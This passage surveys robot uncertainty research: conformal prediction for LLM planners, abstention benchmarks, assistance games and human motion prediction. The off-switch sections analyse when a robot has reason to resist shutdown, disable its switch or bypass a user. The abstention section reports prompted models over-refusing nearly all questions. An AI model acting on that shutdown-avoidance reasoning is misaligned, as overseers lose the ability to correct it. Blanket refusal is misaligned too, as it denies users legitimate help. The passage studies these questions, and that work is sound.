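5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose, often in a natural question such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?"

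Scoring a single letter instead of a whole sentence keeps an option's length from affecting its score. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and give each possible next token a probability. A program could score a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but long sentences would then score lower than short ones with the same meaning. Ren and colleagues compared letter and sentence scoring on phrases such as "a few blocks", where the options varied most in length. The robot asked for help in 79% of cases with letters and in all of them with whole sentences. Correcting the sentence scores for length made no difference, so the multiple-choice format may also produce better confidence estimates.

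Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. An unlucky set of examples could leave the long-run success rate below the target, so they set the cut-off to keep the chance of this at 1%. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, this means aiming for about 89%.

Sometimes more than one option is acceptable, and the guarantee requires only that at least one of them stay in the set. If a person asks for a cola and would be happy with Coke or Pepsi, both may stay. The robot then asks which to bring, although it could bring either.

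### Tasks with several steps

A guarantee for each step is weaker than a guarantee for the whole task. If a task has three steps and each step's prediction set contains the right option 90% of the time, all three sets do so only 73% of the time, assuming independent errors. The steps also affect each other, because the robot's first action changes what it sees next. This breaks exchangeability, which conformal prediction relies on.

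Ren and colleagues therefore count a whole task as one calibration case and score it by the planner's lowest confidence in any correct step. If the planner gave the three correct steps confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the task's score is 0.5. They then find the cut-off in the usual way from the scores of 400 tasks.

When the robot is working, it can't see the later steps in advance, but it doesn't need to. If $f_t$ is the planner's confidence in the right option at step *t* and *c* is the lowest confidence that the cut-off allows, then

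$$\min_t f_t \ge c \quad\text{exactly when}\quad f_t \ge c \text{ at every step } t$$

The robot can apply the same cut-off to each step as it comes. Whenever the right option is in the set, the robot either carries it out or learns it from the person, so the next scene is still like those in the calibration tasks. But longer tasks tend to contain at least one low-confidence step, so the cut-off must allow less likely options and the robot asks more often. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends this approach to teams of robots.

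### Results on real robots

To test the multi-step version, Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort three toy foods onto two plates according to a simulated person's likes and dislikes. The planner, based on Google's PaLM 2-L, had access to only some of these preferences. The uncalibrated baseline in the table kept adding options, starting with the most likely, until the total confidence assigned to them passed a threshold. Ren and colleagues chose that threshold in simulation so that both methods would plan equally well.

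| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request for help | Tasks with at least one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, target 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Uncalibrated baseline | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came very close to its target, although with 50 trials a difference of several points either way could be chance. The robot asked fewer questions with KnowNo than with the baseline and succeeded about as often. Asking for help almost doubled its success rate, but the robot rarely finished a task alone, partly because the experiment deliberately hid preferences it needed to know.

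In a second test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed single instructions with a target of 85%. It asked for help in 67% of cases, compared with 81% for the baseline. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 as the planner, without the physical robot, but it tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. It still met the target, but only by asking for help in 86% of cases.

### Errors in describing the scene

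KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the text given to the planner describes the scene correctly. In the sorting experiment, the object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues avoided putting such items in the same scene. This let them test the planner separately, but a home robot would have to cope with detection errors too. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in movement. The kitchen robot chose a correct plan in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks.

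A later method, described in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), works directly with images. It estimates how likely a vision-language model is to have picked the right object by checking how the model did in similar cases. If someone asks for hairspray and the model picks out a can, the method looks up labelled cases with similar wording and images, and gives closer matches more weight. If the model was right in three of six equally close cases, the robot should be only about 50% confident in the can, however sure the model seems. If there are hardly any similar cases, the method reports high epistemic uncertainty.

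Zhang and colleagues compared this method with KnowNo on requests for objects in cluttered rooms, using Qwen2.5-VL-72B for both. Their method found the right objects more accurately for any given number of questions. It also did significantly better than GPT-5.1 over 70 trials on a real robot, with requests such as "pick all medical objects". GPT-5.1 did no better when it used the same object-detection software, which suggests that its main problem was committing to an object too early.

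The method treats objects as independent, so it may struggle with requests such as "the cup next to the kettle". It also needs labelled cases that resemble the robot's surroundings. Without them, it defaults to the model's choice.

### Wrong answers from people

KnowNo also assumes that people answer its questions correctly. If a robot asks for help with 67% of requests, as the kitchen robot did, and people choose the wrong option one time in ten, an 85% success rate could fall to about 78%. People can easily make this mistake if the question is long or two options sound alike.

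Zhang and colleagues' robot treats an answer as further evidence of what the person wants. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the plastic bowl and 40% to the metal one, and the person replies "the light one". If people are nine times as likely to say this when they want the plastic bowl as when they want the metal one, the probability of the plastic bowl rises to 93%. Later replies can still change that probability. But the calculation assumes that the person is trying to describe the right object, so it handles unclear answers better than false ones.

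### Requests unlike the calibration cases

Ren and colleagues drew their calibration and test requests at random from the same lists of objects and phrases, so the two sets resembled each other by design. In a home, new requests may differ from the calibration set because new people have their own ways of speaking. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) compares a working robot's data to a time series whose pattern may change.

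One remedy is to recalibrate from time to time, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* recommends for robots in long-term use. Another is online conformal prediction, which adjusts the cut-off after every case. Suppose the tolerated error rate is 20%. The robot raises the cut-off by 0.04 each time the set misses the right answer, to keep more options next time, and lowers it by 0.01 each time the set contains the right answer. The changes balance out when one set in five misses the right answer. This keeps the long-run error rate near 20% even if the requests change, but it doesn't limit the chance of error on the next request.

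Online conformal prediction works only if the robot finds out the right answer each time. If it puts a cup in the wrong cupboard and nobody notices, it may count the mistake as a success. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the method to settings where feedback arrives only some of the time.

### Planners without useful probabilities

KnowNo did much worse on harder instructions. *AmbiK*, a 2025 collection of kitchen tasks, pairs each ambiguous task with a clear version. In a kitchen with both ceramic and glass mugs, for example, the ambiguous version asks for coffee in "a mug" and the clear one asks for it in "a ceramic mug". A good planner should keep more options for the ambiguous version. KnowNo did so in 27% of pairs with GPT-3.5 and 16% with GPT-4. The best method tested reached 44%, using Llama-3-8B. Most combinations of method and model led the robot to ask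 nearly always or almost never.

The researchers also repeated KnowNo's original kitchen experiment with GPT-3.5 and got results consistent with the published ones, so a mistake in reimplementing the method probably doesn't explain the poor scores. They think the planners were overconfident. The GPT models in particular gave their first choice much more probability than any other option, even when the instruction was ambiguous. Token probabilities are also unavailable for many of the strongest models, so a robot that relies on one needs another measure of confidence.

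The simplest alternative is to ask the model whether it is certain. In *AmbiK*, this usually gave more accurate predictions than the three conformal methods. It also worked well at some success rates in Ren and colleagues' tests, but it doesn't let a user choose an error rate, so a household that wanted fewer mistakes with medicine could not simply set a lower one.

*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses prompts that request a percentage instead. One has the model choose an action and then state its confidence in it. Another requests a separate confidence for each step of the reasoning. These numbers are easy to obtain, but they come from the same model that made the choice, so they may reflect the same mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, stated confidence did worse than their own method at every number of questions.

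A program can also send the model the same request many times and count how often each answer comes up. LofreeCP, one of the methods tested in *AmbiK*, combines this frequency with how similar the answers are in meaning, then applies conformal prediction. It produced the 44% result above, but with Llama-2-7B it kept more options for the ambiguous task in only 3% of pairs. Repeated sampling also makes the person wait longer.

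Other methods aim to improve the planner's reasoning. *Introspective Planning* (2024) stores worked explanations of which options fit an instruction and why, and gives the planner the most relevant ones when a new request arrives. One version asks the planner directly for the best option and all other possible plans, so it doesn't need token probabilities.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner to produce smaller conformal sets, so that the robot asks fewer questions. In its experiments, the robot consistently needed help less often than with the baselines. Ren and colleagues had tried fine-tuning an older model, GPT-3, on their multiple-choice questions, but it learned the training examples too closely and did badly on new ones.

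### Vague instructions

Sun and colleagues object that KnowNo deals with ambiguity and uncertainty but overlooks vagueness. This is not entirely fair, because KnowNo's tests included the vague phrase "a few blocks". But the tests turned that phrase into a choice between two numbers, which is possible only when the scene leaves few options.

Given the instruction "Clean the table thoroughly", a planner could offer to wipe once, wipe twice or scrub with soap. Calibration requires someone to label which of these is right, but the person who gave the instruction may have no exact standard in mind. Allowing several acceptable answers helps a little, though it may still be unclear whether two wipes are enough.

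Sun and colleagues say that OSSA, an earlier system from their group, can handle vague instructions. When someone tells the robot to clear the table, it puts a whole apple in the cabinet but asks what to do with a cut one. Asking is sensible, but the robot is asking for a missing instruction about the cut apple and doesn't have to decide how clear the table should be.

*CLARA* (2026) has a vision-language model ask clarifying questions about abstract or vague commands. Without these questions, the models overestimated how well they understood the commands and often produced results very different from what the person wanted. With them, the results were more consistent, and a user study found them closer to people's intentions. The system produced visual results rather than physical actions, and it has not yet been extended to working robots, where mistakes such as damaging a table by scrubbing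 it too much can be harder to fix.

### Questions a robot should not answer

A robot has to recognise that it can't answer or act on what it has heard before it can ask a useful question. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, published in December 2025, tests this with questions about videos and 3D scans of homes. Its benchmark, AbstainEQA, has 1,636 questions that the robot should decline to answer and the same number that it can answer. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that the best model in each category declined.

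| Why the robot should decline | Example | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear reference | "What is on the white cabinet?", with several white cabinets in view | 10.6% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 88.6% |
| Preference | "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" | 15.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 75.2% |
| False assumption | "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?", when there is no bear | 39.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 94.2% |
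| Need for physical action | "What is inside the box?", when the robot can only look | 60.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 98.7% |
| Unavailable information | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 86.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 99.1% |

Overall, people declined 91.2% of the unanswerable questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 42.8%, GPT-4o 32.1%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 28.6%, Qwen3-VL-4B 27.3%, GPT-5 22.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.0%. The models did worst on unclear references, the category closest to the two bowls in the kitchen. They seem to detect missing evidence more easily than evidence that fits two objects equally well.

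Unclear questions also made a robot search less efficiently. A simulated robot had to explore a home to find the answer to each question. When the questions were unanswerable rather than clear, its success at reaching the right place fell from 77% to 61%, and it processed 43% more images. Some searches ended too early and others went on too long.

Larger models did only a little better. Qwen3-VL declined to answer 23.6% of unanswerable questions with 2 billion parameters, 33.9% with 8 billion, and 31.3% with 32 billion. With extra reasoning before the answer, the largest version declined only 21.7%. The researchers think that how a model learns to combine text and images matters more than its size.

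Telling the model that it could decline had a much larger effect, but mostly made it more cautious about everything. One prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share from 28.6% to 75.9%, but the proportion of justified refusals fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. In the version with exploration, a more detailed prompt led the robot to decline 99.5% of unanswerable questions, but only half of its refusals were justified. Half the questions were unanswerable, so it was refusing nearly everything.

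Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share from 26.9% to 83.3% on the test questions, but a version trained on the text alone reached 86.1%, and a simple classifier based on word counts reached 85.1%. The models had learned that words such as "who" often appear in unanswerable questions. In a real home, a robot may be able to answer "Who put the vase on the table?" if it saw the person do it, so it needs to check what it has seen and not just the wording.

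### Later tests of abstention

In 2026, models still rarely declined to answer unless prompted to. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading vision-language models on 2,079 examples in April and found that even simple confidence-based rules did better than ordinary prompting. The models declined when an image or text was missing altogether, but when the evidence was poor or contradictory, they tried to interpret it and answered anyway.

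*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether AI models hold back when a robot is given an instruction it shouldn't simply carry out. The 6,069 instructions included unclear ones, such as "Move that over there" with nobody pointing, and impossible ones, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best but held back on only 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed to plan for robots, held back on 16.5%.

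Better prompts and worked examples raised the score for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview to as much as 93.6%, and GPT-5.4 Mini reached 88.6%. These are large gains, but the benchmark contained only instructions that the robot should not carry out. A planner that refused every request would score 100%, so these scores don't show whether the robot would still follow clear instructions.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, September 2026) measured both kinds of mistake using 300 questions about photographs, half of them unanswerable. When three closed-source models were simply asked to reply, they declined 16.3% of the unanswerable questions on average. When asked whether each question was answerable, the same models correctly identified 94.9% of the unanswerable ones, but they also rejected about 32% of the answerable ones.

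The models therefore seem to have much of the information they need but don't use it when they reply. He and Chen found further evidence inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the activations just before a reply distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions quite well. They then trained the model to state whether it would answer or decline before giving its reasons and reply. Its rate of correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3%, and a larger version's rose from 59.3% to 88.7%.

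This result is more convincing than the fine-tuning result from AbstainEQA because He and Chen removed questions whose wording gave the answer away. A classifier that saw only the text of the remaining questions did no better than chance. Their test used single photographs, though, whereas a robot can often make an unanswerable question answerable by walking around a cabinet or asking which object the person meant.

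## Uncertainty about what people want and what they will do

A robot can know what a person wants without knowing what they will do next. Even if it knows that the resident in the kitchen always wants tea at four, it can't tell whether they will get up now or finish a chapter first, or which way round the table they will walk. A robot can also predict behaviour without knowing the preference behind it. If the resident leaves the room whenever the robot starts vacuuming, the robot can plan for an empty room without knowing whether they hate the noise or are just making way.

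A robot can understand what a person says and still not know what they want or what they will do. For example, if the robot offers to carry the teapot and the resident says "No, I can manage", the meaning is plain, but the robot may not know whether the resident would secretly have liked the help, or whether they will now try to lift the full pot with one hand.

A person's preferences can also stay the same while their condition changes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, treats preferences and condition separately. For example, a resident who usually enjoys conversation may be too tired for it today. The robot can't observe tiredness directly, so it has to estimate how tired the resident is and stay open to correction.

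### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. The robot keeps a belief state over possible goals. After each action, it raises the probability of the goals that made the action likely. For this it needs a model of how people choose, and the usual one is noisily rational choice, in which people tend to pick what serves their goal but sometimes don't:

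$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a';\theta)}}$$

Here *s* is the situation, θ is the person's goal, and *Q* measures how well action *a* serves that goal. The sum is over all available actions. β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the best action.

Suppose the resident wants either tea or a sandwich, with equal probability, and can open the cupboard or the fridge. If they want tea, opening the cupboard is worth 2 and opening the fridge, which has the milk, is worth 1. If they want a sandwich, opening the cupboard is worth 0 and opening the fridge is worth 2. With β = 1, someone who wants tea opens the fridge first 27% of the time, and someone who wants a sandwich does so 88% of the time. If the resident opens the fridge first, the probability that they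 want a sandwich rises from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 77%.

The probability depends heavily on β, rising only to 54% with β = 0.1 but to 99% with β = 5. A robot that sets β too high, overestimating how deliberately people act, will infer far too much from an absent-minded look in the fridge.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A robot that learns from someone's behaviour that they want coffee should help them get some rather than start wanting coffee itself. People who work efficiently also make poor teachers for a robot that learns by watching. For example, a person making their usual cup doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot has stood on the hotplate too long.

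*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot helping a person as a two-player game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. The person therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without a separate reward for teaching or learning. Later papers often call such games assistance games.

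An example in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows why teaching a robot can differ from doing the task well. A person makes two office items, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that saw this would conclude that the person prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

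Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies for the person and the robot reduces to solving a POMDP. Its hidden state combines the state of the world with the person's preferences, so 100 world states and 10 possible preferences give 1,000 hidden states. The robot only needs to track the current world state and its belief about the preferences. This POMDP is much easier to solve than the general problem of two players with private information, but it is still too hard to solve exactly in a realistic home.

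*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how badly a robot can do if it assumes that people act as though they were alone. A person and then a robot each add one block to a tower of two. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other, mixed shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot gives that shape a probability of only 20%. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the mixed shape would have done the same half the time, so the probability rises only to 33%, and the robot puts the last block on top. Starting with a block on top would not have helped the person either. If the robot initially gives the mixed shape a probability above two-thirds, the person can't correct it in time.

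Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot treat the block's position as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the mixed shape could have made that obvious by placing a block on top, so the robot infers that a block at the side means the other shape. They prove that this method gives the best possible result in games where each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. They did not test it with people, who may not know that they are signalling. Someone who wanted the mixed shape but happened to put their block at the side would now get the wrong shape.

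### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about preferences can also give a robot a reason to let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, *U*. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0.

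Suppose the robot is about to throw out a stack of old newspapers. There is an 80% chance that the resident would be glad, which is worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that they are keeping the papers for a reason, in which case throwing them out is worth −20 points.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Throw them out | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

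Waiting is best because the resident will stop the robot in exactly the cases where stopping is better. In general, if the person always decides correctly,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do on its own. They are equal only if the robot is already sure whether the action is good or bad. Listening in the Tiger puzzle is worthwhile for the same reason.

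The argument holds only if the person's decision depends on *U*. A power cut would stop good and bad actions alike, so the robot would have reason to guard against one. The robot must also have no aim except the person's benefit, and asking must not reduce that benefit. If interrupting the resident took away 5 points, waiting would be worth only 3, and the robot would throw the newspapers out without asking.

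Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit, which is that the robot in their game can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information, such as the resident's diary, might have a reason to disable the switch, read the diary and then decide for itself.

### People who make mistakes

If the resident gives the wrong answer one time in ten, waiting for them is worth 6.8 points, which is still better than acting alone. Waiting becomes worse than acting alone when they are wrong more than a third of the time. But this limit depends on how sure the robot is. If it thinks there is a 98% chance that the resident would be glad, acting at once is worth 9.4 points, and waiting becomes worse at an error rate of about 4%.

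A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. But an overconfident robot would also ignore a competent adult who tried to switch it off. Making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies is also a poor solution. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

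Earlier work on the off-switch game assumed that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and allows any pattern of mistakes and any belief the robot might hold. The robot's choice then depends on just five statistics. The result is much more general, but a robot would still have to estimate how often, and when, a particular person makes mistakes.

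*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compares models of human behaviour with real people in a version of the video game Minecraft. An assistant that can't see the plan helps a player build a house. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. A model that approximated noisy rationality predicted people's actions poorly and completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players completed 25%. A model that combined imitation of recorded players with planning completed 26% and predicted people's actions much better.

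Laidlaw and colleagues used this more realistic model to train their assistant. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than when they worked alone. If a player broke a block in a wall that was too high, the assistant could learn the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

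This is a fairly good reply to the objection that people are irrational, because an assistance game can use any model of human behaviour that predicts well. However, the players could see a blueprint of the finished house on their screens, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and people at home often don't.

### People who know different things

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that a robot may have reason to avoid being switched off even if the person never makes a mistake. In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

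| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best rule is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which averages 1 point. The pair averages 1.75 points if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only with code for 2.0, because code for 1.0 does little harm on the wrong system.

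Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often, even though both seem like obvious ways to make it defer more. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision.

The assistant in this example bypasses the user for the user's own benefit, but it would bypass the user just as readily if the numbers in its table were wrong, and the user would have no chance to stop it.

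### A wrong model of preferences

All these games assume that the person has a utility function, a consistent set of values for every outcome. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games can represent uncertainty about which utility function someone has, but not about whether they have one at all. The resident may want both to be left alone and to be nagged about their pills, with no settled view of which matters more. A robot that assumes there is a hidden ranking will keep looking for it, and may eventually become confident in one that it has in effect made up.

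*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but drops part of this assumption. Preferences are incomplete if someone neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank another, no matter how much of the lesser one is at stake. The paper treats obedience to a shutdown command as a special case of the assistance game, and requires that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task not affect each other. This would stop a robot from ignoring a shutdown command so that it could finish cleaning the kitchen. It doesn't determine what the robot should do about the pills when the resident has no ranking.

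The objection also applies to narrower models. If the robot considers only tea and a sandwich, but the resident opened the fridge to check whether the light works, updating will never lead the robot to the right answer. It would at least help if the robot could detect that none of its explanations fits well.

### Predicting where a person will walk

The formula for noisily rational choice can predict how a person will walk if *Q* is higher for steps that lead more directly to their destination. The robot applies the formula one step after another to forecast where the person may be over the next few seconds.

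Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, keep the formula but treat β as the robot's confidence in its model instead of a measure of how rational the person is. Someone who walks round a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but if the robot can't see the spill, its model will explain the movement poorly.

The robot holds probabilities over about ten values of β and updates them after every step. In a simplified version with two values, suppose a step to the left has a 2% chance if the model is reliable and a 20% chance if it isn't, and the robot starts out 95% sure that the model is reliable.

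| Observed so far | Probability that the model is reliable | Forecast chance that the next step is to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 95% | 3% |
| One step to the left | 66% | 8% |
| Two steps to the left | 16% | 17% |

The robot spreads its forecast over more of the room, without having to identify why the person is turning. The planner rejects any point where the probability of a collision is above 1%, so the robot can pass quite close to the person when the forecast is narrow but has to leave more space when it is wide. The method gradually gives older observations less weight, so the forecast narrows again once the person moves as expected.

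The 1% limit is somewhat optimistic because it applies to the riskiest single moment on a path, and the risk over the whole path can be higher. Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to make up for this.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared adaptive confidence with two fixed values of β, 0.05 (very unsure) and 10 (very sure).

| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Drone's travel time |
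|---|---|---|
| Known destination, clear floor | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Coffee spill unknown to the drone | Greater with adaptive confidence | Shorter with adaptive confidence |
| Two known destinations, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with adaptive confidence |

Adaptive confidence therefore helped when the model was wrong and did no harm when it was right. But the two fixed values were extremes, and a moderate one might have come closer to matching the adaptive method. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the drone.

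*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extended the approach to several robots and people, but its forecasts also ignored how people would respond to the robots. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) made the approach fast enough for a robot moving at up to 1.1 metres per second among people. The program simulates 8,192 possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor and can update one person's forecast 125 times a second. It is 300 times as fast as a simple version on an ordinary processor and about 30 times as fast as an optimised one.

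Lu and colleagues tested the robot in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres with up to five people. At first it was too cautious, because the forecasts filled most of the free space. They fixed this by making the forecasts rule out fast movement for anyone the camera saw standing still. This gives the robot more room, but the forecast will be too narrow if someone standing still suddenly walks off. The robot had some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. People also often changed course in response to the robot, which made them harder to predict.

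### Reading social cues

A robot that can predict someone's path may still not know whether they want it to come over. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this problem using a wheeled rubbish bin in a university café. Over five days, a researcher secretly steered the bin towards people, including some who were busy or talking. Of its 106 approaches, 42 ended with someone throwing something away.

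Bu and colleagues then used the recordings to test an automatic system. A simple detector looks for a person glancing at the robot, or for the robot coming within 1.2 metres of someone who hasn't glanced at it. The system then sends a short video clip to a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which analyses it five times and judges each time whether the person wants to interact. The measure of uncertainty is

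$$u = 1 - \frac{\text{number of analyses that give the most common answer}}{5}$$

If four of the five analyses agree, *u* is 0.2, and if three agree, it is 0.4. When *u* is above a set threshold, the robot probes, meaning it keeps signalling that it is available and watches for a clearer reaction. Otherwise the model chooses whether to approach, leave or probe.

An expert judged that 80 of the 108 actions the system took after glances (74%) were correct. The written descriptions of people's behaviour were accurate in only 60% of cases, so the model often judged a person's intention correctly despite getting details wrong. The robot probed 22 times because of high disagreement, and the expert considered 10 of these probes appropriate. In the other 12 cases, the person had given a clear signal that the robot should have acted on.

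Bu and colleagues stress that *u* is not a calibrated probability and use it only as a rule of thumb for when to hold off. With two possible answers and five analyses, *u* can take only three values, and all five analyses may share the same mistake. The system also judges each clip separately, so if someone turns away from the robot twice, it doesn't combine the two refusals. A belief state would let it combine them.

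## Contextual uncertainty: what the situation calls for

A robot can see a room clearly, understand an instruction and know what the person wants, and still do the task badly because it doesn't know what matters in that place. Researchers usually call this missing knowledge "context", but they rarely define the word. In *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025) searched twelve years of robotics papers and found 58 that relied on the term "social context". Only four defined it, and two of those definitions were limited to the positions and movements of people and robots.

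### Two meanings of context

Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, study robots that receive an incomplete instruction in an unfamiliar place. Their example is "locate the barrel with the hazardous content". Contextual uncertainty, as they define it, has three parts:

- what counts as success and which things are relevant, such as what marks a barrel as hazardous
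- where those things are
- which physical steps the task needs, such as pulling off a tarp that covers a label.

In research on human-robot interaction, context has more to do with norms, roles and hazards. Thompson and colleagues define the social context of an interaction as all the attributes of the people, robots and places involved, and of their relationships, that influence what happens. It includes a person's role as visitor or resident. It also includes safety constraints, which they treat as hard limits on a robot's behaviour, and the norms of a place, which they treat as soft limits.

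Both meanings concern whether a robot recognizes what is relevant. For example, a robot may never have considered why a packet of medicine is on the table. This differs from not knowing which bowl is plastic, where the robot already has the question and lacks only a fact needed to answer it.

Context helps Ravichandran and colleagues' robot find out what its goal is, whereas norms limit how a robot may reach a goal it already knows. Their formal model is a POMDP with a reward of +1 for finishing with the goal met, −1 for finishing without it, and 0 for the steps in between. The reward is therefore the same whether or not the robot had permission to pull the tarps off someone's barrels.

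The definition has to cover norms because the same action can be right in one room and wrong in another. Suppose a robot mops the kitchen with its camera on, and nobody minds. It then does the same in the bathroom while someone is in there. If it couldn't tell that the room was a bathroom, its uncertainty was perceptual. If it recognised the bathroom but didn't know that people object to cameras there, its uncertainty was contextual. If it knew about the objection but suspected that the person had fallen and couldn't answer, it may have faced a moral question.

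Ravichandran and colleagues' three parts don't capture the bathroom case well, because the robot knows what "mop the floor" requires, where the floor is and how to mop it. But a definition limited to norms would leave out the tarp case. The broader definition given earlier covers facts, hazards and norms, so it includes both cases.

Context can include time as well as place. Sinha and colleagues point out that turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance. The switch and the room are the same every day, so the robot would have to check a calendar to know whether maintenance is scheduled.

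### How CLUE searches for what matters

Ravichandran and colleagues' system, CLUE, has a language model guess what is relevant and then sends the robot to check. It works in a loop:

1. The language model reads the instruction and writes down its current hypothesis: the goal, what it has confirmed, what it suspects, what it has ruled out, and what it still needs to find out.
2. It chooses a concept to look for, such as "barrel", and the program searches a 3D map that the robot builds as it moves. Each point on the map has features that the program can compare with words. If nothing matches "red backpack", the model can try "backpack" and then "bag".
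3. The program groups matching points into candidates, finds a place from which the robot could view each one, and suggests a short route past them all.
4. The robot goes to a candidate and inspects it by putting a specific question to a vision-language model, such as whether the barrel has hazardous content. If something is in the way, the robot can move it.
5. The language model revises its hypothesis and chooses the next action, until it gives an answer or runs out of actions.

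In the barrel task, the map showed three possible barrels. One turned out not to be a barrel, and tarps covered the other two. The robot removed the tarps and read the signs underneath, which showed that one barrel held water and the other dangerous chemicals.

The matching score in step 2 compares the concept with a few background words, such as "ground" and "wall":

$$\kappa = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+\sum_b e^{s_b}}$$

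Here *s* is the similarity between a point on the map and the concept, and $s_b$ is the point's similarity to background word *b*. A high score means the point looks more like a barrel than like a wall or the ground. The score isn't the probability that the point is a barrel, so the robot has to go there and check.

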